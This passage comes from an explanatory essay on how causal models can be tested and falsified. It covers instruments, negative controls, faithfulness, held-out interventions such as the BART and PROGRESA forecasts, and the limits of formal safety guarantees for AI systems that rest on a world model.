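The weighted average is the failure rate that would follow if someone heated every bearing from outside. If it were 40% at low demand and 46% at high demand, the graph would be wrong, perhaps because high demand also raises the pressure in the line. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for finding such constraints. It also points out that adding an arrow from the first variable to the last removes the constraint but leaves the implied independences unchanged, so a method that uses only independences could not distinguish the two graphs.

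Instruments give a third kind of test. An instrument is a variable that influences the action, has no other route to the outcome, and is independent of the hidden factors. The two crews in the previous section are an example, if crews affect failures only through the settings they choose. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that dates from 1995, proves an inequality that every instrument must satisfy. With two crews and two settings it amounts to four conditions, one of which is:

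    P(throttled and fails | crew 1) + P(throttled and survives | crew 2) ≤ 1

Suppose each crew throttles 90% of its pumps. Of all the first crew's pumps, 30% are throttled and fail, while 80% of the second crew's are throttled and survive, which adds up to 110%. If a controller throttled every pump, at least 30% would fail according to the first crew's records, but at most 20% according to the second's. If the plant assigned pumps to crews at random, the crews must differ in something besides their settings, such as how often they grease the bearings.

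The inequality detects only large violations. If 18% of the first crew's pumps were throttled and failed, the sum would be 98%, and the records would pass even if grease explained the whole difference between the crews. The inequality also doesn't help when the action is continuous, such as the exact opening of a valve. *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs*, a 2012 paper on extending the inequality to other graphs, notes that the records are unconstrained in that case.

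*Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to find every constraint that certain graphs place on the distribution of the records. It applies when each recorded variable has finitely many values and no connected group of confounded variables involves more than one hidden cause. If the true distribution satisfies all the constraints, the graph could have produced it, so no further test of that distribution can refute the graph.

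Engineers can also calculate the same effect in two ways. If the plant records both wear and temperature, they might estimate the effect of throttling once by adjusting for wear and once by using temperature in the front-door formula. If the estimates are 12% and 17%, and there is enough data to rule out chance, at least one set of assumptions is false. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, because both methods can be wrong in the same way. For example, adjusting for a pump's age and adjusting for its model may give the same wrong answer if neither reflects wear. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) calls the guarantees from this sort of robustness check elusive.

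### What a single breakdown can refute

Accidents show engineers how a system behaves outside its usual range. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests a causal graph against the way one abnormal event spread. The test relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph makes vibration the only cause of bearing temperature. During a fault that began with vibration, the temperature reaches a level seen in one hour in 10,000, while vibration reaches only a level seen in one hour in ten. If the graph were right, the chance of such an extreme temperature at that vibration level would typically be at most 0.1%.

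Orchard and colleagues prove that their tests limit false rejections and have power against many incorrect graphs. Using the tests requires knowing where the fault began, or at least a limit on how many variables it directly affected. The tests also assume that nobody selected the event for its extreme readings, which is hard to justify for accidents because they are often noticed through such readings.

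### Comparing several plants

Some tests require records from several environments, such as plants or hospitals. One simple test is to compare how often pumps with the same recorded wear and setting fail in each plant. If the rates differ, either the failure mechanism or some unrecorded factor differs between plants.

To look specifically for hidden confounding, engineers can check whether the way plants choose settings is related to the way their pumps fail. Return to the original pumps, with wear unrecorded, and suppose that plants differ only in how many bearings are worn:

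| Bearings worn (unrecorded) | Pumps throttled | Throttled pumps that fail | Full-speed pumps that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 22.5% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 36.5% | 17.0% |

Plants that throttle more pumps have more failures at each setting. A pump's failure is therefore related to the settings of other pumps in the same plant, even after accounting for its own setting. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that this pattern appears exactly when there is hidden confounding. Their proof assumes that mechanisms vary independently from plant to plant, and that either the operators' rule or the distribution of the hidden factor differs between plants. If plants that throttle more also buy sturdier pumps, the mechanisms are not independent, and the test can give a false positive.

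A later version, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025), fits one regression for the treatment and one for the outcome in each environment, then tests whether the coefficients vary together across environments. The researchers tried it on records of twin births in the United States, with the state of birth as the environment. The covariates were real, but the researchers simulated the treatment and the outcome so that they knew the five confounders. Over 250 repetitions with a 5% threshold, the method raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time when it was given all five confounders. When some were missing, it detected the problem more often than two earlier methods did.

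These error rates depend on fitting the right kind of curve. In a simulation where the true relationships were quadratic, straight-line regressions raised the false alarm rate above 5%. Adding environments improved detection faster than adding records to each one, but most operators have few plants to use as environments. A rejection shows only that the treatment was confounded, the mechanisms were not independent, or the regressions had the wrong form.

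### Negative controls and existing trials

A negative control is an outcome that the action cannot affect but a suspected hidden factor would. A leak last week is a negative control for throttling a pump today, because wear could have caused it but throttling could not. Suppose 30% of worn pumps and 5% of sound ones leaked in the week before operators chose the setting. In the original plant, 22% of the pumps that operators went on to throttle would have leaked that week, compared with 6% of the rest. Throttling cannot have caused this gap, so the operators were responding to something connected with the pumps' condition.

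This extra column distinguishes the original plant from the plant with no hidden cause, even though their records of settings and failures are identical. It does not show whether throttling helps, because the plant where throttling does nothing could show the same gap. A negative control also cannot detect hidden factors that do not affect it. If operators throttled pumps because of a smell unrelated to leaks, the leak rates would match and the confounding would remain.

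If a trial already exists, engineers can compare its result with the estimate from records. A past trial that throttled pumps at random would have found a failure rate of about 12%, against 29.2% among the pumps that operators throttled. Karlsson and Krijthe's 2025 paper describes several methods based on such comparisons, including some that estimate the strength of the confounding. These methods assume that the effect carries over from the trial's population to the population in the records, so a discrepancy may mean only that the pumps were different. Agreement supports the estimate only for the action in the trial. Operators may restart pumps for hidden reasons that don't affect their decisions to throttle, so agreement on throttling doesn't validate an estimate for restarts.

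### Different graphs that pass the same tests

The first plant in the opening table fits a second graph just as well:

    throttle setting ← bearing temperature → failure

In this graph, operators throttle pumps that run cool, and throttling has no effect. Both graphs imply that setting and failure are independent once we know the temperature. But throttling every pump would lower the failure rate from 18% to 14% under the original graph and leave it at 18% under this one. We can't distinguish the graphs with any test of independence, but we might with timestamps, if the log shows that bearings cooled only after operators throttled the pumps. *Causal inference of post-transcriptional regulation timelines from long-read sequencing in Arabidopsis thaliana*, a 2025 study of how plant cells process RNA, treats a graph that passes its tests as inconclusive if many other graphs would pass too,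 and relies on experts to interpret it.

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, and Pearl notes that observational data cannot refute it. Engineers who add an arrow wherever they have doubts therefore get a graph that is harder to test and determines fewer effects.

### Why independence is hard to test

Checking for independence is easy when the variable we hold fixed has a few values, such as hot and cool, but hard when it is continuous, such as temperature in degrees. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution where it holds, then the test has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

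No two bearings have exactly the same temperature, so finite data cannot rule out that any apparent link between setting and failure arises because both depend on temperature in some very intricate way. The theorem also covers tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal, such as a test of whether a failure mechanism is the same in two plants.

Useful tests have to assume that the relationships are reasonably simple. Shah and Peters propose predicting the setting from temperature, predicting failure from temperature, and checking whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The false alarm rate approaches the chosen level if both predictions improve fast enough as data accumulate. An engineer then has to judge whether the prediction methods suit the plant, which is a more familiar task than judging an independence test directly.

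### Effects that nearly cancel

Algorithms for causal discovery, which learn a graph from data, usually also assume the converse, called faithfulness, which is that if two variables are independent, no causal path connects them. Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Suppose one unit of throttling cools a bearing by 0.5 units, and each unit of temperature adds 0.6 units of damage. Each unit of throttling also slows the oil, which adds 0.3 units of damage directly. The total effect is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. An algorithm that finds no correlation between throttling and damage will remove the arrow between them. If the plant then fits jackets that hold the bearing's temperature constant, each unit of throttling will add 0.3 units of damage, although the learned graph implies it has no effect.

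Exact cancellation has probability zero under any smooth distribution of effect sizes, but near-cancellation is common. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) generated random linear systems of ten variables, each connected to two others on average. In about 90% of the systems, at least one real dependence had a correlation weaker than 0.01, and in about 70% at least one was weaker than 0.001. It takes about 40,000 records for a correlation of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error, and about 4 million for a correlation of 0.001.

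Given enough data, such an algorithm will find the right class of graphs for any one faithful system. But no single sample size is enough for every such system, so engineers cannot know that theirs is. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) shows that assuming a minimum strength for every real dependence would restore a guarantee, but simulations suggest that many systems violate this assumption. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Since Faithfulness Fails* that neural networks have the same problem and could not reliably recover even small graphs from fairly large samples. A method in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) recovers some links that the usual assumption would miss, but it also adds extra arrows and wrongly excludes others.

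Uhler and colleagues point out that if all the variables are recorded and their causal order is known, one can test each possible arrow directly without assuming faithfulness. In the example, comparing pumps at the same temperature would reveal the harm from slow oil.

### Which assumptions the data can reach

Suppose a graph has passed every available test in ten plants. The tests concern only the variation in those plants' records, so they give no information about whether the failure mechanism would stay the same if an agent reversed the flow. The assumptions behind a prediction differ in how far existing data can reach them:

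| Assumption | What existing data can do | What remains open for a new action |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding | Refute it, through negative controls, several environments or past trials | Whether a hidden factor escaped every test |
| Modularity | Support it locally, if other mechanisms stayed the same when the rule for choosing actions changed | Whether the new way of acting disturbs them |
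| Unchanged mechanisms in the new setting | Refute it, or support it locally, for conditions recorded in both settings | Whether they match in conditions recorded in only one |
| Functional form | Refute it, or support it locally, within the recorded range | The shape beyond that range |
| Complete list of pathways | Refute it for actions already taken | Any pathway that only the new action opens; the data do not bear on this |

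Modularity is easier to examine if the plant has a history of changes. If a new crew or a software controller once took over the throttles, an analyst can check whether worn pumps at a given setting kept failing at the same rate. If they did, the failure mechanism stayed the same through that change, though the next controller might behave in ways that lead the fitters to stop greasing the pumps.

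Choosing what to hold constant between settings is partly a choice of functional form. Suppose an additive raised the failure rate of pumps from 10% to 20% in one plant, and the rate without it in a second plant is 60%. Doubling that rate gives an impossible 120%, and adding ten points gives 70%. Assuming that the additive ruins the same share of pumps that would otherwise survive, one in nine, gives 64%. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, accept that data can partly test whether an effect is constant on a given scale. They argue that extending this constancy beyond the observed data requires explicit assumptions about the mechanism, and that researchers have published few examples of mechanisms that would justify doing so.

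### Expert judgement and physical theory

When the plant's records can't test an assumption, engineers have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. For example, lubrication theory predicts that the oil film supporting a rotating shaft gets thinner as the shaft slows, so there is reason to expect trouble at a tenth of full speed even if no operator has ever run a pump that slowly. The evidence for this comes from experiments on other bearings, and it applies only if the pump's bearing resembles them. A calculation for clean oil and an undamaged shaft may be badly wrong for a worn pump full of grit. Theory also covers only the processes that someone thought to include, so even a correct model of the oil film can't predict that a new lubricant will dissolve the seals.

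Experienced operators may know about such things without having recorded them. Their judgement is most useful when it is specific enough to check, as when a fitter predicts that throttled pumps will show more old leaks. It is weakest for novel actions, because their experience comes from the same history as the records. Ten operators who agree may have learned from one another or from the same few breakdowns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be.

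Engineers can limit the damage from a wrong guess about structure by restricting what the guess can affect. In *From Guess2Graph* (2025), experts' guesses determine the order in which an algorithm runs its independence tests, but not the results. Good guesses help the algorithm make better use of limited data, and each test remains as valid as before even if the guesses are bad.

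## Testing predictions on interventions held back or newly tried

Engineers can learn more than existing records show by trying an action, or finding one already tried, and comparing the result with the model's prediction. A held-out intervention is one whose results developers keep from the model until it has made its prediction. The prediction depends on every assumption behind it, including those about hidden causes, unchanged mechanisms, the shapes of curves and missing pathways. Comparing it with the result is therefore the strongest check available on structural assumptions, whereas an independence test checks only one consequence of a graph. Even so, two errors can cancel and make a wrong model's prediction look right.

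The test is most informative when researchers assign the intervention at random. Todd and Wolpin (2023) review economic forecasts tested this way in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They point out that randomisation gives the treated and untreated groups the same mix of unrecorded factors. If a model fitted to one group mispredicts the other by more than chance would explain, the error comes from the model.

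Hiding the records of an action that operators chose themselves is not an adequate substitute, because confounding can make a correct model disagree with those records, as it does for the original pumps.

### Designing the test

Suppose engineers have run pumps at 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of full speed, assigning each pump a speed at random. If they hold out a random tenth of the records, the training data will still include all four speeds, so the model can do well just by memorizing the failure rate at each. Holding out every record at 40% tests whether the model can predict the effect of a speed that is not in its training data.

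The engineers can then repeat the test, holding out different speeds. Holding out 60% tests prediction between known speeds, holding out 40% tests it one step beyond them, and holding out both speeds tests it two steps beyond. If the average error grows from 1 point to 3 and then to 10, they have good reason to distrust a forecast for 10% of full speed. Small errors would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the oil film might fail between 40% and 10%.

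Todd and Wolpin's review describes how Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin tested a model of work, fertility and welfare use. They fitted it to data from several American states and held out Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower, because forecasting far outside the range of the data is a harder test than forecasting for a random sample. They judged the model's forecasts plausible, and more plausible than those of a purely statistical model.

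Developers should commit to a prediction before they see the result. Economists often rework a model until it fits their data, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence that the model is right. Schorfheide and Wolpin analysed this as an incentive problem in which a policymaker rewards two modellers for how well their models fit. In their numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half the sample and giving the modellers only the treated group or only the untreated group. For the same reason, engineers who adjust a model after seeing a held-out result need a new intervention to test it again.

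The choice of group to hold out also matters. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a welfare programme that some eligible people are too ashamed to use. Researchers cannot estimate the strength of that shame from data on people who were never offered welfare, so a model fitted to those people may overestimate how many would claim. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the model to people who were offered welfare and predicting the behaviour of those who were not. But this is an easier test than forecasting the effects of a novel action, because no data from a treated group exist for a novel action.

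Finally, a forecast should do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the action has no effect, extrapolating in a straight line or adding up the effects of separate actions. An elaborate model can do so for some outcomes but not others. Todd and Wolpin (2003) report in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* that Keane and Wolpin's model of young men's careers predicted later white-collar employment better than a simpler statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse.

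### Forecasting demand for a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden chose BART, an electric rail system then under construction around San Francisco, as a severe test of a new way to predict how people travel. As he recalls in ACCESS Magazine, planners mostly used gravity models, which treat the number of trips between two zones as proportional to the zones' sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. These models gave little guidance about an entirely new form of transport.

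McFadden instead modelled each person's choice. In his model, known as the multinomial logit, the probability of choosing option i is:

    P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

V_i is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, such as its cost, its waiting time and the walk to the stop. Researchers can estimate the weights from people's choices among existing options, such as cars and buses. A train is a new combination of familiar attributes, and including it in the model adds one more term to the sum over options.

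McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when BART was running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. BART's initial forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

McFadden says the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons". His team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would use buses once BART opened. A correct share can hide several errors, so engineers should also compare a model's intermediate predictions with what happened. A model that was right about BART's share but wrong about how people reached the stations could badly mispredict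 the effect of closing a station car park.

The logit formula can also go wrong when a new option closely resembles an old one. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, recall McFadden's own example of red and blue buses. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The company paints half its buses blue. If the model treats the blue bus as a new option with the same attributes, it will predict that each of the three options gets a third of commuters. But repainting buses gives drivers no reason to switch, so half of commuters should still drive.

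### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997, Mexico introduced PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families when their children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the results using only data from families that had not received the payments.

School had been free for everyone, so the records contained no variation in its price. But children's wages varied, and a child who goes to school gives up a wage. The 2006 paper shows how to use this. Let y be the family's other income, w the child's wage and τ the subsidy, and let s be 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The family can then spend:

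    y + w(1 − s) + τs  =  (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s)

The right-hand side describes a family without a subsidy whose other income is higher by τ and whose child's wage is lower by τ. For example, a family with an income of 660 pesos, a child's wage of 550 and a subsidy of 200 has 860 pesos to spend if the child attends school and 1,210 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 860 and a child's wage of 350 has the same options. If the two families have similar preferences, the second family's choice predicts what the first would choose with the subsidy.

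The table compares these forecasts with the effects that the experiment measured, in percentage points of enrolment.

| Children | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Girls aged 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |

The forecasts for girls were consistently too low but much better than assuming no effect. For boys, the overall forecast was close only because the errors for the two age groups nearly cancelled. For boys aged 14 and 15, assuming no effect would have been more accurate.

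The method also requires unsubsidised families with the right incomes and wages. About a tenth of the children had no suitable match. When Todd and Wolpin forecast the effect of a 50% larger subsidy, the share without a match rose to 38% of girls and 64% of boys. An engineer can count unmatched cases before running any trial to see how far a proposed action is from past conditions.

Another weakness is the assumption that a child who is not at school works for pay. In the PROGRESA data, 44% of girls aged 15 did neither. Todd and Wolpin show that once a child can also stay at home, the two families no longer have the same options, and a forecast requires assumptions about the form of the family's preferences.

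Todd and Wolpin make such assumptions in their 2003 paper. In their model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child will go to school, work or stay at home. They fitted the model to control families and to treated families before the programme began. The table shows the results for children aged 12 to 15 in households without land. The ranges come from applying the model to three groups of families and from measuring the experimental effect in three ways.

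| Children | Attendance with the subsidy, predicted / actual | Effect of the subsidy, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9% / 74.4% | 6.4–10.1 points / 7.9–11.5 points |
| Boys | 77.1% / 76.3% | 7.7–10.8 points / 3.1–6.8 points |

The predicted attendance rates were within a percentage point of the actual ones for both sexes, but the model overestimated the subsidy's effect on boys. In the three groups of boys without the subsidy, actual attendance was between 69% and 73%, and the model predicted that it would be about 80% with the subsidy. Checking only the treated group's attendance would have missed this error. The error matters for planning because a planner compares actions by the difference between their predicted results.

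Chance may explain part of the gap for boys. Comparing treated and control boys in 1998 gave an effect of 3.8 points, but with only 262 treated boys and 182 controls, the standard error was at least 4 points. An experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish an effect of 4 points from one of 10. In the full sample, which included households with land, the measured effect was about as large for boys as for girls.

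Both forecasts assume that a peso of subsidy affects a family's choice in the same way as a peso of lost wages. Researchers who also used data from treated families later found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would have. The overall forecasts were accurate enough that this difference was not obvious from them.

After the test, Todd and Wolpin used their model to compare other programmes. One would stop paying for the early grades, which nearly all children attend anyway, and raise the payments for later grades by 43%. The model predicted that this would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at a similar cost. Another would pay families 5,000 pesos a year whether or not their children attended school. The experiment supports the first forecast more than the second, because the first programme uses the same kind of payment as the one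 tested. Todd and Wolpin report in their review that another team's model, which had a different structure, gave a similar forecast for doubling the subsidy. Both models could still be wrong about a subsidy that nobody had tried.

### Other successes and failures

The review covers several other tests that held out one group from an experiment or a policy change:

| Forecast | Data used to fit the model | Held-out data | Result |
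|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' attendance in India | Teachers paid by attendance | Teachers on flat pay | Accurate |
| Where families in Boston move with housing vouchers | Families with no voucher, or one restricted to low-poverty areas | Families with an unrestricted voucher | Accurate |
| Moves from welfare to work in Canada with a wage subsidy | Welfare recipients without the subsidy | Recipients offered it | Accurate in British Columbia, too high in New Brunswick |
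| Work and welfare use after a benefit reform in Minnesota and Vermont | Minnesota's control group | Minnesota's treated group, and Vermont | Poor in both states |
| Spending on food in Mexican cities after cash transfers | Untreated families, and treated families before the transfers | Treated families afterwards | Wrong direction for food's share of spending |

The American benefit reform shows that a model can fit observed data well and still predict a policy's effects badly. The reform let people keep more of their welfare benefits when they earned money. Some of the models that the economist Eunhye Choi fitted to Minnesota's control group matched its patterns of work and welfare very well. But the models predicted a small decrease or an increase in hours of work, and in Minnesota's experiment the reform reduced hours substantially. In Vermont, the models predicted that more people would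 use welfare, but the experiment found no change. The Vermont forecast also assumed that unrecorded influences on work and welfare were similar in the two states, which randomising within each state could not guarantee.

In the Mexican food study, the researchers thought the model had predicted wrongly because it left out who received the money. Families usually spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer, so the model predicted that the transfers would lower this share, but it rose. The programme gave the money to women, while the model represented the transfers only as extra income and treated each household as a single decision-maker. Among households headed by single women, the relationship between income and food spending stayed stable after the transfers.

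These cases are too few and too varied to give a general success rate, and researchers may be less likely to publish failed forecasts. But the cases show that models based on untreated people can sometimes predict the effects of a new programme, and that a model's fit to existing data is a poor guide to whether its predictions will be accurate.

Experiments have also found errors in estimates for programmes that had already run, which should be easier than predicting the effects of new ones. In 1986, Robert LaLonde compared the result of a randomised trial of job training with estimates from several standard non-randomised methods. The estimates differed widely from one another and from the trial's result. Later work that Todd and Wolpin review found that such methods did well for another training programme only when the comparison group came from the same surveys and local labour markets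 as the participants, and the data included many variables related to why people joined.

### Unseen gene perturbations

Biologists can test forecasts on a much larger scale. In a gene perturbation experiment, they switch a gene off or change its activity, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. There are too many possible combinations of genes to test them all, so biologists would like to predict the effects of untested combinations from the effects of perturbing single genes. Held-out tests are easy to set up because the experiments are already interventions.

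A test can include interventions at different distances from the training data. For example, the effect of perturbing a new pair of genes is easiest to predict when the training data include perturbations of each gene separately, harder when they include only one of the two, and hardest when they include neither.

For a new pair of genes, a natural baseline adds the effects of perturbing each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale. An elaborate model is useful only if it does better than this baseline, especially where the genes interact. The average error over all genes can be misleading, because a forecast of no change will look accurate if most genes barely respond.

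Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported in 2025 that the deep-learning models they tested did not outperform simple linear baselines. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their additive method on data about combinations of genes. It predicted better than earlier deep-learning approaches, but only about as well as a linear version of the same model. Their theory guarantees correct extrapolation when its assumptions hold, but the test provided no evidence that the model's flexible, nonlinear part helped with these data.

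### What new experiments add

When no suitable intervention exists, engineers may be able to run one. Suppose they randomly assign 400 of the original pumps, throttling half and running the rest at full speed. The random choice has no connection with wear, so it removes confounding, and it also ensures that both settings appear for every kind of pump. The three plants with identical records would then give different results:

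| Plant | Expected failure rate when throttled, minus the rate at full speed |
|---|---|
| Hidden wear, throttling helps | −12.0 points |
| No hidden cause, throttling harms | +17.3 points |
| Hidden cause, throttling does nothing | 0 points |

The measured difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the trial would very probably identify the right plant, which another million ordinary records could not do.

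A trial can also distinguish causal graphs that pass the same independence tests. The records in the previous section fitted both a graph in which throttling cools the bearing and one in which operators throttle pumps that already run cool. If engineers set the throttle at random, bearing temperature will change with the setting under the first graph but not the second.

A few experiments can be enough to settle a whole causal graph. Suppose independence tests have shown which variables are directly connected, there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and no effects cancel. Any experiment that randomises only one of two connected variables then shows which way the arrow between them points. To plan the experiments, engineers can give each variable a different binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second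 digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment will randomise only one of them. This takes 3 experiments for 8 variables and 10 for 1,000. If engineers can randomise only one variable at a time, they may need 7 and 999.

These are counts of experiments, each of which may need many trials. Hidden causes increase the number of experiments needed, and many variables, such as wear, may be impossible to set. Even the whole graph would not show the shapes of the mechanisms outside the tested range. An experiment that randomises pumps between half speed and full speed can show that speed affects failure, but not what happens at a tenth of full speed.

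Choosing experiments that target the remaining uncertainty can save many trials. Suppose the leaks from the previous section have already ruled out the plant with no hidden cause. The two remaining plants would have failure rates of 12.0% and 16.4% if a controller throttled every pump, and 24.0% and 16.4% if it ran them all at full speed. The rates differ more at full speed, so the engineers would need to run only about 300 randomly chosen pumps at full speed to have at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong plant, compared with nearly 700 if they throttled them. The most informative trial may also be the most dangerous, which is why Khanzadeh and colleagues look for the smallest intervention on which the remaining models disagree.

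Yu's two environments, described earlier, are an extreme case. They differ only in the reward for an untried action, so one trial of that action lets the learner achieve zero regret, meaning no shortfall from the best achievable reward. Repeating the familiar action would not show which environment the learner is in, because its result is the same in both.

A single trial is enough because there are only two possibilities and the outcomes are certain. If the untried action succeeded 60% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, the learner would need about 65 trials to identify the environment with at most a 5% chance of error. If the engineers had left out a third possibility, such as a pump that works normally for a month after its flow is reversed and then fails, no number of short trials would reveal it.

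### Theorems about capable agents

Some theorems seem to make it unnecessary to test each prediction. They state that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved one in 2024 for agents that perform well under a wide range of interventions on their environment. Richens and other colleagues proved another in 2025 for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends the 2025 theorem.

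The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and actions and fixed transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice among several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n and from any starting state, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from such an agent's choices. Suppose we want to know p, the probability that restarting a pump clears a blockage. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can open valve A and then clear the blockage in at most k of the next 100 restarts, or open valve B and then clear it in more than k of them. If 100 restarts usually clear about 30 blockages, a competent agent will open valve B when k is 5 and valve A when k is 80. By varying k, we can find where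 its choice switches, which will be near 30, and conclude that p is about 30%.

For a deterministic agent, the error of this estimate is at most:

    √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 30%, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes, and to agents that randomise their actions, provided δ is below one half. The paper also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals.

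These theorems still require evidence about novel actions. To apply the 2025 theorem to reversing a pump's flow, engineers would have to know that the agent is nearly optimal at goals that involve reversing the flow many times. They could learn this by watching it pursue those goals, but reversed flow would then no longer be untested. An agent trained only on ordinary records would also choose between valve A and valve B, and the procedure would turn its choices into a probability, but that probability would reflect how the agent expects reversed flow to behave, which could be wrong.

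Two features of the theorem limit its use for safety. First, the error bound is loose for rare events. With the same n and δ, if an action causes a disaster 0.1% of the time, the bound on the error is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability of the disaster. Second, the theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof relies on the agent returning to the same state and repeating the action. The theorem therefore does not apply to irreversible actions, such as one that makes a pump seize permanently.

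### Actions that nobody can safely try

A full trial of some actions would cause the harm that the prediction is meant to prevent. Engineers can sometimes try a reduced version instead, such as using a smaller pump, running it for a shorter time or changing only one site. Predicting the effect of the full action from the result is a transport problem, so they need reasons to think that the relevant mechanisms do not change with scale.

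Suppose that reversing a pump's flow warms its bearing by 2 degrees a minute, and that the bearing seizes after warming by 60 degrees. A ten-minute trial on a hundred pumps would cause no failures, but an hour of reversed flow would wreck every pump. A model that predicted no failures in the short trial would pass, whether or not it represented the heating. If the engineers also recorded temperature, they would see a 20-degree rise and have a warning. To predict what happens after an hour, they would still have to assume how the temperature continues to rise and know how much warming a bearing can withstand.

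A trial at a few sites can also miss effects that appear only when everyone takes the action. Todd and Wolpin note that a subsidy that draws many children out of work would probably raise the wages of those still working, making school less attractive. When they simulated the subsidy with children's wages 25% higher, the predicted gain in schooling fell from 0.54 to 0.46 years for girls and from 0.54 to 0.37 years for boys. Similarly, reversing one pump at a time would not show how the line pressure changes when a controller reverses them all at once.

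People may also respond differently to a trial than to a permanent change. Lucas's tax example showed that the effect of a measure can depend on whether people expect it to last. Fitters who know that an engineer is watching a pump for one afternoon may inspect it more carefully than they would if reversing the flow became routine.

If even a reduced trial is too dangerous, engineers can test the model on safer actions that involve some of the same mechanisms. For reversed flow, they might cut the oil supply to a spare bearing on a test bench and check whether the model predicts how fast the bearing heats up. A correct prediction would support that part of the forecast, but engineers would need a separate test to find out whether the pump's seals can withstand pressure from the wrong side.

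## What a safety guarantee can say about an unprecedented action

When engineers cannot fully test an action, they may look to mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that no more than 15% of a plant's pumps fail. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

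Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide a safety guarantee, because testers may miss a failure and conditions may change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, which could make the estimate wrong.

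### A valid proof from a wrong model

The verifier's proof is always relative to the world model. The first line below is what the verifier proves, and the second is what the plant needs:

    P_model(harm | do(a)) ≤ b
    P_real(harm | do(a))  ≤ b

Suppose the verifier relies on the model trained on the original plant's records, which predicts 11.9% failures at full speed and 29.2% with throttling. With a limit of 15%, the verifier would approve full speed, which actually causes 24% failures, and reject throttling, which causes 12%. The plant would end up with the dangerous setting even though every step of the proof is correct.

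If the model's probability of harm for action a is off by at most e, the second line holds with b + e in place of b. Engineers can estimate e for a familiar action by running a randomised trial. For a novel action, they have to derive e from causal assumptions, for example that the action replaces only one mechanism and that the model includes every pathway to harm. They can't use an average error over many actions as e, because a planner tends to pick actions whose harm the model underestimates.

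Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification in a model that goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

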